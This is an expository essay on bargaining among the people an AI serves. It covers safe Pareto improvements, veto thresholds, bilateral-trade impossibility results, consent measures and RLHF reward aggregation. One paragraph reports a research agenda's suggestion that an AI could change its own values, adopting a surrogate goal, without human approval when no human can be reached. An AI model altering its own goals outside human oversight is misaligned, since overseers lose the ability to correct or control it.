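Forbidding A makes Sam better off and Nora worse off under every rule. But as before, the ban excludes lotteries that both would prefer, such as the one that gives A a one-in-seven chance and is worth 8 to each of them.

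If the robot makes the choice every week, it can avoid most of the bad luck by running A every fourth week instead of drawing lots. Sam then always averages 7.25 a week over any four weeks, though one of those weeks is still bad. Two states deciding where to put a single shared facility can't take turns, so the loser must either bear the loss or be compensated afterward.

### Why they may not agree on a rule

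Nora and Sam could agree on one of these rules before the robot starts work, but they would probably argue about which. If A is allowed, Nora does best with the random chooser and Sam with the Nash solution. If A is forbidden, their preferences are reversed. So choosing a rule is another bargaining problem, though with less at stake.

The people an AI serves may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. In one version, each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A coin toss to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 3, but if each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5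 without a deal and will refuse. Even a driver who expects to crash may claim to expect a win, to support a demand that the other give way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes a similar point, that whether two people are better off playing Chicken or getting $5 each depends on how they would play.

Delegating the negotiation to capable AI systems does not necessarily solve this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out.

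### A desert, two armies and a change of instructions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for deals that avoid these disputes. They call a change to the delegates' instructions a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the delegates would have played. The principals can therefore adopt such a change without predicting the negotiation or agreeing on what is fair.

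In their main example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a delegate, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, and the invader's payoff is 5 and the victim's is −5. The table gives the other payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| What the delegates do | Both armed | Neither armed | Neither armed, as the new instructions score it |
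|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

By default, each country tells its delegate to do whatever is best for that country. Both delegates will raise armies, because a country is better off armed whatever the other does. They then face a game much like Chicken, in which each wants to demand the desert if the other will back down. War is possible, and the countries don't know how likely it is.

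The countries now forbid their delegates to raise an army and tell them to treat the case where both demand the desert as if it were still worth −3 to each. A country could do this by paying its delegate according to the last column. The delegates then face the same payoffs for demanding and refraining as they did when both sides were armed, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, each country gets what it would have got before.

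The false score for the clash is essential. If the delegates knew that the clash was worth 1, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, and both countries would always get 1. Aliceland would then be worse off whenever Bobbesia would otherwise have backed down and left it with 2. The false score removes the war while preserving each side's bargaining position.

If each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4, the chance of war is 1/16, and the change would raise each country's expected utility from 0.75 to 1. Neither country has to believe that the delegates will play this way to accept the change.

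Sam's lottery could leave him below his baseline after the draw, but this change carries no such risk. However, its baseline is whatever the delegates would have agreed on or fought over, which may be bad. A country whose delegate would have backed down still gets 0.

### What the construction needs

The countries must be able to bind their delegates and see each other's instructions. If Aliceland disarmed its delegate unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and gain 5. So each country has to disarm its delegate only if the other gives a matching instruction, and otherwise tell the delegate to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the principals can write such conditional instructions, every safe Pareto improvement is an equilibrium, meaning no principal gains by changing only its own instructions. The proof assumes that the original game gives each principal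 at least the amount the others couldn't stop it from getting. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that principals could write these instructions as contracts with human delegates, with each contract referring to the others, or as programs on a public blockchain.

They also make two assumptions about the delegates. First, a delegate never chooses a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponents do, and removing dominated actions from the game doesn't affect how the delegate plays. Second, delegates play two games with the same payoff structure in the same way. To show that these assumptions are consistent, they imagine that each delegate owns a book with one page for every possible payoff structure. The delegate removes dominated actions from any game it faces until none remain, finds the page that matches the resulting game and follows its recommendation.

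The second assumption is easier to doubt. People often coordinate on whatever stands out, and a delegate may treat a fine for both sides claiming a desert differently from a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if such context matters, it belongs in the description of the game, but their formal results leave it out. An AI system that reasons only from payoffs might satisfy the assumption, but one that learned to negotiate from human writing, in which wars and fines are very different things, might not.

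Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another of their examples, two people each deploy a robot. The robots work better on the same project, but their owners prefer different projects. Robot 1 always does better by stealing from a resource that robot 2 manages, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can forbid it to steal but have it evaluate projects as if it were still stealing and robot 2 were still guarding. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard. The robots negotiate over projects as before, and every possible result is better for both owners.

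A safe improvement can replace a wasteful result but can't change a Pareto-optimal one, since any change would make somebody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game in which the delegates may reach (4, 0) or (0, 4). If the two were equally likely, a guaranteed (3, 3) would be better for both on average, but no safe improvement achieves this, because whoever would have got 4 would lose 1. Finding safe improvements is also computationally hard in general.

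The principals may also disagree about which of several safe improvements to use. If one version let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides demanded it, Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a principal can accept whichever version the other demands, since in cases like this one any version avoids the war.

### Whether each side would want to take part

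Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals can't or won't estimate how the delegates will play. A principal who does have an estimate and expects to win may worry that agreeing to soften a conflict will encourage the other side to push harder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when such a principal would still take part. In their model, each principal submits a program that can read the other principal's program before it acts.

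In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. One principal values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the other has the reverse values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. If each principal is confident that the other's assistant will yield to a program that accepts only its owner's favourite slot, both will submit such a program and there will be no meeting.

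A *renegotiating* program first works out what the two programs would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they act on their defaults. Here, if both propose the third slot after a clash, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

A principal does no worse by adding renegotiation to her program if the other side's program treats the new version no worse than it would have treated the default. She gains if the other program proposes the same improvement, and otherwise her program falls back on its default and she does as well as before. So she will renegotiate if she is certain that the other side won't punish her for it and she prefers to renegotiate when it makes no difference to her.

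This leaves open which improvement to propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks a result from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, they prove that each principal is willing to go far enough that everyone gets at least their lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. That payoff is 1 each in the scheduling game, and with two principals it is roughly what each would get by conceding everything. The guarantee can't be raised, because in some cases principals who meet all the assumptions get no more than this.

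How much this protects someone depends on what they would get if they conceded fully. Without a Pareto constraint, the worst Pareto-optimal policy for Sam is A, so he is guaranteed only 2, less than the status quo gives him. With the constraint, the Pareto-optimal policies run from (14, 5) to (6, 9), so Nora is guaranteed 6 and Sam 5.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the model is idealised. It assumes that principals can read each other's code exactly, can check that it follows a given template, and have already agreed to play through programs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the same transparency can also make things worse, because it may make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

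### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and his co-authors did their work, has since published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The center expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its own values without human approval, for good safety reasons. This could prevent the AI from adopting a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. Opponents would then threaten the new goal instead, and would do less damage if they carried out the threat. If no human were left to approve the change, the AI couldn't make it, so the center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human.

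The researchers also list open problems with the incentive result. It assumes that principals commit at the same time, but in practice one may commit first and announce it. The researchers think the set-announcing program needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which others could exploit. Principals may also make higher demands from the start if they expect a safe improvement to protect them from the harm of a clash, just as people with insurance may take more risks.

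They distinguish two standards that might rule this out. The first requires that a party's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part in the improvement. The second requires that its demands be the same as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% had it known that the other side would refuse to take part, meets the first standard but not the second. It isn't clear which standard the other side would insist on.

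The rest of the agenda is mostly planned work. The group wants to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe improvements, persuade AI companies to avoid such commitments when they would lose little by doing so, and prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. Its informal impression so far is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

### How often a safe improvement exists

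Forbidding armies worked for Aliceland and Bobbesia because the unarmed part of their game had the right structure. Many games have no such part. An earlier paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, addresses this with *token games*. The players first commit to particular actions in the real game depending on which symbols are chosen, then choose among the symbols, which mean nothing by themselves. *Expanding and Evaluating*, by the same two researchers, also lets the players pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or sell a stake in the result to an outsider.

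Payments help in a version of Chicken where the second driver has a third choice, conceding, which is worth 8 to the first driver and 0 to the second whatever the first does. The second driver would never concede by default, since swerving is always better for them. But suppose the first driver wins the token game. The second driver then concedes and the first pays them 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3 instead of the usual 5 and 1. If neither token is to swerve, they draw lots between crashing and both swerving, with odds that make the result worth −2 each instead of −9. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, so the structure is the same and no payoff goes down.

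Selling a stake works even when no player can concede in this way. In ordinary Chicken, the drivers' payoffs total −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. They could agree never to crash and sell an outsider the right to the 24 this saves whenever the tokens call for a crash. In those cases, they would settle the payoffs between themselves as if they had crashed. If the outsider thinks each token has a 1/6 chance of calling for driving on, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds, which the drivers can split in advance. They must keep the price secret until they have played, so that it doesn't reveal what the outsider expects. They must also be unable to make other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a crash more likely.

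Sauerberg and Oesterheld then measured how often the different methods work. They generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They removed actions that a player would never choose, then computed whether each kind of safe improvement existed.

| Method | Share of games with a safe improvement | Share where both players can gain |
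|---|---|---|
| New instructions to delegates, as for the desert | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Agreement on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Token game, destroying some gains | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Most of the increase from allowing payments comes from games in which only one player can gain. Such an improvement satisfies a Pareto constraint, but the other player has no reason to agree and could block it under a unanimity rule. The player who gains can't safely pay for the other's consent, because at least one possible result in these games already gives the players the largest total available. If that result came up, the payment would leave the payer worse off.

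The figures are probably a poor guide to how often real disputes would allow a safe improvement. Random payoffs have no equivalent of war, which is bad for both sides, and removing conflict should help most where it harms everyone. On the other hand, using payments assumes that players can transfer utility without loss or a budget limit. This brings back the common unit of utility that the Nash solution and the Pareto constraint avoid. The assumption may be reasonable for firms, but much less so for a couple or for states fighting over territory.

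When players have more ways to improve a game, they are also more likely to disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that both players could gain but preferred different safe improvements in 0.2% of all games for the delegates' instructions and 8.4% for token games with payments. In the second group, a player who accepted the other's favourite improvement got on average only 9% of the most they could have gained. Using the Nash solution to choose among the improvements gave each player about 62%, and other standard solutions, including Kalai–Smorodinsky, gave similar results.

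## Consent, vetoes and large numbers of principals

So far, Nora and Sam's robot has judged policies itself, discarding any that it expects to leave one of them worse off. Under a unanimity rule, it may still propose B, but it adopts B only if Nora and Sam both say yes.

Consent protects people against the system's mistakes about them. The robot rates B at 7 for Sam. Suppose he has just started working nights, and B is worth only 4 to him because the robot would vacuum outside his bedroom every morning. The status quo is worth 5 to him. If the robot relies on its own estimate, it adopts B and makes him worse off, but if it has to ask him, he refuses. Small error rates matter more when a system has many principals. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of misjudging each of 1,000 people in this way, a policy that it expects to harm nobody has a 63% chance of harming at least one of them.

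But this protection also lets people refuse policies that would benefit them, perhaps because they misread the proposal or resent the other person.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

If each of n people independently objects with probability p, a proposal that needs unanimous consent passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If each person has a 0.1% chance of objecting, that probability is 37% with 1,000 people and about 0.005% with 10,000. For a proposal to have an even chance among eight billion people, each person's probability of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. Objections of conscience that no offer can overcome make unanimity even less likely, but one person's misunderstanding is enough to block a proposal.

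The calculation assumes that people object independently, and often they don't. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to 20 unions, each of which votes as a bloc and has a 0.1% chance of objecting. The proposal then passes 98% of the time. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that intermediaries such as advocacy organisations could represent the public in decisions about AI, including whether to build a system at all. This would reduce the number of vetoes, but intermediaries can be wrong about what the people they represent want, so each person loses some of the protection that consent was meant to provide.

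Lowering the threshold slightly helps much more than one might expect. If 99% of the 1,000 people must agree, and each has a 0.1% chance of objecting, the proposal fails about once in a hundred million times. If each has a 2% chance, the proposal fails about 99% of the time under a 99% rule but almost always passes under a 95% rule. With such a threshold, the result depends on how common objections are, whereas under strict unanimity a single objection blocks the proposal.

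### Holding out

Even people who would gain from a proposal may refuse it to get a larger share. Suppose ten households want to buy a snow-clearing robot that costs $6,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of them. If they split the cost equally, each gains $400. But if all ten must sign, each can refuse to sign unless it receives the whole $4,000 gain. If nine signatures are enough, a household that refuses gets nothing, because the other nine can buy the robot for $667 each and still gain $333.

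In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe each voter's consent under unanimity as an essential resource over which that voter has a monopoly. They expect people to be rewarded for stubbornness. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, argues that bargaining costs also grow with the size of the group. When only two people bargain, each knows that refusing will destroy the deal, but someone who needs the agreement of many others feels less responsible if the deal fails.

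*The Calculus of Consent* proposes choosing the voting threshold that minimizes the sum of two costs. The first is the cost a person expects to bear from being outvoted, which falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first and then steeply near unanimity.

| Members who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if being outvoted costs ten times as much |
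|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 901 |
| 51 | 30 | 6 | 36 | 306 |
| 80 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 92 |
| 95 | 2 | 28 | 30 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The best threshold is 80 for ordinary decisions and 95 when being outvoted would be very harmful. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their rights or property. They mention towns where the owners of 20% of the neighbouring property can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting the owners of the other 80% to accept an exception is far easier than getting everyone to.

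The first row, in which any one member can act for the whole group, describes how some people already share software. In their example, any resident can order repairs to her own street at the town's expense. She gets most of the benefit and pays a small part of the cost, so the town repairs too many streets. A shared AI assistant has the same problem if any member can set it to work on a common budget.

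Unanimity can also give the wrong answer when people vote based on their own information. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014), which studies a group voting on an outsider's offer, finds that large groups decide correctly under majority rule but make mistakes under unanimity. One reason is that a refusal changes the result only if everyone else accepts, so a voter who has seen a warning sign may conclude that so many people can't all be wrong, and accept too.

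### Private valuations between two people

Agreement can fail between two people who are not being stubborn at all. Suppose Sam has the use of the robot on Saturdays, and Nora wants to buy this Saturday from him. The day is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure that such a sale takes place whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Their assumptions are:

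- One seller has a single object that can't be divided, and there is one buyer.
- Each knows only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent, can take any value in their ranges, and have ranges that overlap.
- Neither minds risk, and a dollar is worth the same to them however the bargaining turns out.
- Either can refuse to take part if, knowing their own valuation, they expect to lose.
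- Nobody outside puts in money.

To cover every possible bargaining procedure, it is enough to consider mediators to whom both people tell the truth. For any procedure, a mediator could ask both people for their valuations, work out what each would have done, and carry out the result. If either person could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by behaving differently in the original procedure.

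Suppose such a mediator arranges the sale whenever Nora values Saturday more than Sam does. If Saturday is worth v dollars to her, the chance of a sale is v/100. She could always claim a slightly lower value, so to keep her honest, her expected gain must rise by v/100 for each extra dollar that Saturday is worth to her. Her expected gain must therefore be at least v²/200, which averages $16.67 over her possible valuations. By the same reasoning, Sam's expected gain must also average at least $16.67. But the sale creates an average gain of only $16.67 in total, so the mediator needs at least another $16.67 on average from someone else.

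Without outside money, the best they can do on average is to trade only when Nora's valuation is at least $25 higher than Sam's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple procedure that does this. Sam and Nora each name a price, and if hers is at least as high as his, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, Sam asks for two-thirds of his valuation plus $25, and Nora offers two-thirds of hers plus $8.33. If Saturday is worth $40 to him and $60 to her, he asks for $51.67, she offers $48.33, and they don't trade. They miss 44% of worthwhile sales this way, but because these are the sales with the least to gain, they still get 84% of the possible benefit.

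The loss has an upper limit in many cases. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that it is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, questioned the assumption about money and found that fully efficient trade is possible if people's utilities don't respond too strongly to their private information. A later version adds that sufficient risk aversion can also make it possible. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out efficient bargaining between real people, but it shows that goodwill and a clever procedure may not be enough.

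### A shared project for a large group

The problem is much worse when a large group has to accept or reject a single project. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) models a project that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows what the project is worth to them, which may be negative, and the valuations are independent. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group adopts a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows that the project is worthwhile overall.

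Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why compensating the losers can fail in a large group. Suppose three-quarters of the people would gain 1 from a project and the rest would lose 1. If each person who gains pays one-third, there is enough money to pay each person who loses 1 in compensation. But someone who gains can claim to be a loser, and so receive 1 instead of paying one-third. Only the risk that his false claim will stop the project, and that he will lose his gain, might deter him. That risk is real in a group of ten, but among thousands of people one report almost never decides the outcome. People who gain therefore have a strong incentive to understate their gains, which leaves too little money for compensation.

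In a version of this example where neighbours tend to have similar valuations, Lehrer and Neeman show that the probability of adopting the project is below a limit proportional to 1/√n, so a group a hundred times larger has a limit ten times smaller. Under their general theorem, which allows for this kind of correlation and for many kinds of utility function, neither the decision nor the payments can depend on what people report once the group is large enough. The group must then either keep the status quo or force the project on some people who lose by it.

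Their result doesn't rely on hold-outs, because they assume that people veto a project only if it would leave them worse off than the status quo. Real groups face both problems. Most owners of shared oil fields in the United States agreed that running a field as a single unit was more efficient. Yet according to research that Lehrer and Neeman cite, the owners of up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas had not fully done so by 1975, more than a century after the country's first oil discovery in 1859. This fits the theorem, but hold-outs could have produced the same delay.

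### What a better-informed mediator could change

An AI mediator that knew more about its principals could weaken the assumption that valuations are private. Suppose the robot has watched Nora and Sam for a year and can tell that this Saturday is worth $55 to $65 to her and $35 to $45 to him. The ranges no longer overlap, so a price of $50 suits them both whatever their exact valuations. If it can only tell that both valuations lie between $45 and $55, it still can't arrange every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, but the average subsidy needed falls from $16.67 to $1.67.

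The robot has to get this information from people who know how the robot will use it. Once Nora realises that the robot sets prices by watching her, she has a reason to show less interest in Saturdays, just as she had a reason to misreport her beliefs about the cake.

For a large group, knowing that a quarter of the people will lose doesn't help the mediator unless it also knows which quarter. Lehrer and Neeman assume that decisions depend on how many people report each valuation, not on who they are. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had shown that a mediator who takes identities into account can carry out almost any decision rule if people's valuations are even slightly correlated. The mediator offers each person a bet on what the others will report, designed so that only honest people want to take it. Lehrer and Neeman object that the mediator would have to know what each person believes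 about every other person, and that keeping track of this would take too much work. The objection about work is probably weaker for a capable AI system than it was in 2000, but the objection about beliefs still applies. An honest person can also lose one of these bets, so the method fails if people can back out once they see the result.

A government or the system's developer could also pay the subsidy that Nora and Sam need. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results showing that trade becomes nearly efficient when there are many buyers and sellers, so a neighbourhood that traded robot hours might do well. But a large market doesn't help with a policy that everyone has to live under, because nobody can buy a different one from someone else.

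People must remain free to refuse a mediator's proposal, however much information the mediator has. It might reduce haggling by committing to a single final offer. But if it overrides someone's refusal because it predicts that they will benefit, they lose their protection against its mistakes.

### Paying the people who lose

Economists often call a change an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they do. Nora could compensate Sam for option A by taking over his share of the cleaning. This test approves A even if she never does, while a unanimity rule gives her a reason to offer because Sam can block A.

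In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock use consent to test whether a claimed harm is real. Their example is a factory whose smoke harms nearby residents. If the harm is greater than the cost of cleaner equipment, the residents could pay for the equipment, and everyone should agree to the deal. If no such deal is possible even when bargaining costs nothing, they conclude that the harm is "only apparent and not real". This conclusion is too quick, because the residents may be too poor to pay what clean air is worth to them. The example also assumes that the factory has a right to pollute unless paid to stop. If the baseline were clean air, the factory would have to pay the residents.

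Lehrer and Neeman's result also limits compensation in a large group, because people can't be relied on to report their own losses. Payments would have to depend on things others can check, such as how close someone lives to a new data centre. This will underpay some people, and under strict unanimity one underpaid person is enough to stop the project. So a designer who uses compensation in a large population will probably also need a threshold below unanimity.

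### Agreeing on the procedure

People who would veto some individual decisions may still all agree to a procedure that allows them. Suppose a group expects many proposals, each worth 5 to those who favour it and −3 to those who oppose it. If the majority decides, a member who expects to oppose one proposal in five gains an average of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 per proposal. If decisions must be unanimous and only one proposal in twenty would pass, she gains an average of 0.25. Buchanan and Tullock argue on these grounds that everyone could rationally consent to a rule that falls short of unanimity. They assume that people don't know which side they will be on. Someone who expects to be in the minority every time would expect to lose 3 per proposal, and so has no reason to agree to majority rule.

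Agreeing early can also get around the obstacle to trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had found procedures that make trade efficient without a subsidy, though someone who already knows their own valuation may expect to lose. If Nora and Sam adopt such a procedure before they know what each Saturday will be worth, it can give each of them an expected gain of $8.33 a week. Both would sign up, but the arrangement fails if either can pull out in a week when they expect to lose.

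Consent to a procedure covers only what people agreed to. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, describes people who authorise a representative to choose from a stated list of options for one year. They haven't authorised whoever drew up the list or agreed to a second year. An AI agent may go through many such steps in an afternoon, so a single consent form seems less useful here than Farzulla's advice to record who controlled each step, who authorised it and when that authority expires.

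### Consent and good results

Farzulla's main concern is that researchers treat low conflict as a sign of consent. People may put up with a decision because they can't leave, or because objecting costs too much. A controller may also do what people want without any of them having appointed it. The paper therefore separates who actually decides, whether the affected people authorised this, and how well things turn out. It counts a decision as authorised when

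$$\sum_i s_i\,c_i \;\ge\; \theta\sum_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is person i's stake, $c_i$ is 1 if she consents and 0 if she doesn't, and θ is the threshold. Unanimity is the case θ = 1, in which everyone with any stake has a veto. Farzulla regards any lower threshold as a practical compromise that falls short of the principle.

Weighting consent by stake can change the outcome when the threshold is below 100%. Suppose 9,910 people gain slightly from a plan that would ruin a village of 90. If everyone counts equally, 99.1% consent, which is enough to pass a 99% rule. If each villager's stake is 100 times as large as anyone else's, only 52% of the total stake consents. Weighting therefore addresses the worst feature of near-unanimity, which is that the outvoted 1% may be the people with the most to lose. But somebody has to set the weights, and people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes.

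Silence causes a similar problem. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users accept a change, 20 refuse and 280 don't answer. Consent is 98% if silence counts as a yes and 70% if it counts as a no. Farzulla recommends reporting both figures. The paper doesn't measure actual consent. It proposes a formula for predicting conflict, which did worse than a simpler model in the paper's own simulations. The paper's distinctions are useful without the formula, but nobody has yet shown that they work in practice.

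### Making it easier to stop than to act

The principals also need to know what the system will do if they don't agree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that if people's wishes are too chaotic to work out, a new AI system should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. That is sensible for a system nobody relies on yet. For one that already runs a hospital's drug supply, it would be safer to continue the last policy everyone accepted, though this gives anyone who likes that policy a reason to block a new one. Farzulla adds that a right of veto means little if an automated system acts before anyone has time to use it.

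Yudkowsky also thought that preventing an action should require less agreement than taking one. Ruling out one of 1,000 options leaves 999, while choosing one rules out the rest. He imagines that our distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. That wouldn't justify filling our lives with cheesecake now, he says, but it would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, but the case for this asymmetry doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal.

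For a single yes-or-no question, the asymmetry between blocking and approving is just a high threshold, because if a proposal needs 90% support, slightly more than 10% can block it. Yudkowsky also requires more agreement for actions that fix the future more narrowly. He considers how strongly people feel as well, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires a common scale, as a weighted sum does.

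Making an action easier to stop than to start works best when stopping is harmless. If an AI system is running a vaccination programme, a small group could cause deaths by halting it. Small groups could also block every option if each one is unacceptable to a different 10% of the population. A designer could limit both problems by letting a small group halt an action for a few days but requiring a larger group to extend the halt.

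## How present AI systems handle people who disagree

Developers of language models mostly settle disagreements during training, by merging many people's judgments into one score, and those people rarely learn that they disagreed. Vetoes and voting thresholds suit a system that instead asks people before it acts.

### One score from many annotators

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer, and train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

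The standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their rewards r(a) and r(b). A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 0.69 means odds of two to one. If $n_{a\succ b}$ annotators preferred a to b, the developers look for the rewards that minimise

$$\sum_{a\ne b} n_{a\succ b}\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}\right).$$

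*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach suits people who are all estimating the same fact with some error. If two-thirds of the annotators like long answers and one-third hate them, the model treats the minority's choices as mistakes about a quality everyone is trying to measure. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports evidence that standard training may narrow the range of views a model expresses.

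Bachmann and colleagues note that the people an AI system affects are usually not the ones who label its data, though they may have views about which labels to use and whose to trust. So many users may dislike even an answer that every annotator prefers.

### Four answers and three annotators

Ge and colleagues proved that reward models can violate unanimity. Even when every annotator has ranked every answer and all of them prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer may not get the higher reward.

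Their proof covers *linear* reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose there are two features, length and politeness. Two of three annotators value each word at 1 and each point of politeness at 4. The third only wants short answers, so each word counts as −1 and each point of politeness as 0.

| Answer | Words | Politeness | Value to each of the first two | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
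|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 250 | 100 | 650 | −250 | 0.860 |
| X | 150 | 100 | 550 | −150 | 0.542 |
| Y | 50 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Z | 48 | 1 | 52 | −48 | −0.004 |

All three annotators prefer Z to Y, and they split two to one on each of the other five pairs. The best-fitting linear reward adds about 0.0032 per word and 0.0022 per point of politeness. Z is two words shorter than Y and one point more polite, so it loses 0.0064, gains only 0.0022, and scores below Y.

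The five disputed pairs cause this. For each of them, the formula fits best with a reward gap of 0.69 in the majority's favour, but the two weights can't produce that gap for all five, so the fit is a compromise. The one unanimous pair has almost no influence on the fit, because Y and Z are so alike that no reasonable change in the weights moves their rewards far apart.

An error of 0.004 hardly matters, but the same weights also score answers that nobody has compared. Suppose one answer has 200 words and no politeness, and another has 100 words and a politeness of 50. All three annotators would prefer the second. The reward model gives the first 0.64 and the second 0.43, so it predicts that 55% of people will choose the first. If the annotators had compared this pair, the weights would have shifted toward politeness. So even where everyone agrees, what the model learns depends on which answers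 the developers showed the annotators.

The violation disappears if each answer can have its own reward. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the same formula then ranks answers as the Borda count does, by how many comparisons they win. W wins 6 of its 9 comparisons, X and Z win 5 each and Y wins 2, so Z ranks well above Y. But a list of separate rewards can't score new answers, which are all a deployed model writes.

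### What a better rule can repair

The theorem covers the standard formula and a wide family of others with convex penalties. Ge and colleagues then tried penalising the reward model only when it ranks a pair of answers differently from the majority. This recovers the majority's preferences whenever they form a ranking that a linear reward can express, but it can still violate unanimity. They proved that the same is true of every linear rule whose only input is which answer in each pair the majority prefers, since that input doesn't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one.

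Ge and colleagues offer a rule that respects both. It builds a ranking from the top, considering for each place the answers that a linear reward could put there without contradicting any unanimous preference, and picking the one that beats the most rivals by majority. In the example, it ranks the answers W, X, Z, Y. The rule assumes that a linear reward could represent each annotator's own ranking. It also requires the majority's preference on every pair, which developers would have to estimate from samples. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and did not test the rule against existing methods.

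Their proof has a small error, because it gives the larger group weights under which that group would not share the supposedly unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof uses a wrong value and that correcting it saves the theorem. A larger weight on the second feature fixes the proof.

Respecting unanimity helps the third annotator very little. The repaired rule must still put W first, because two of the three annotators rank it first. A language model trained to write the top-ranked answer would always give the third annotator the one she likes least. Unanimity protects people only on points where everyone agrees, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) observe in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows.

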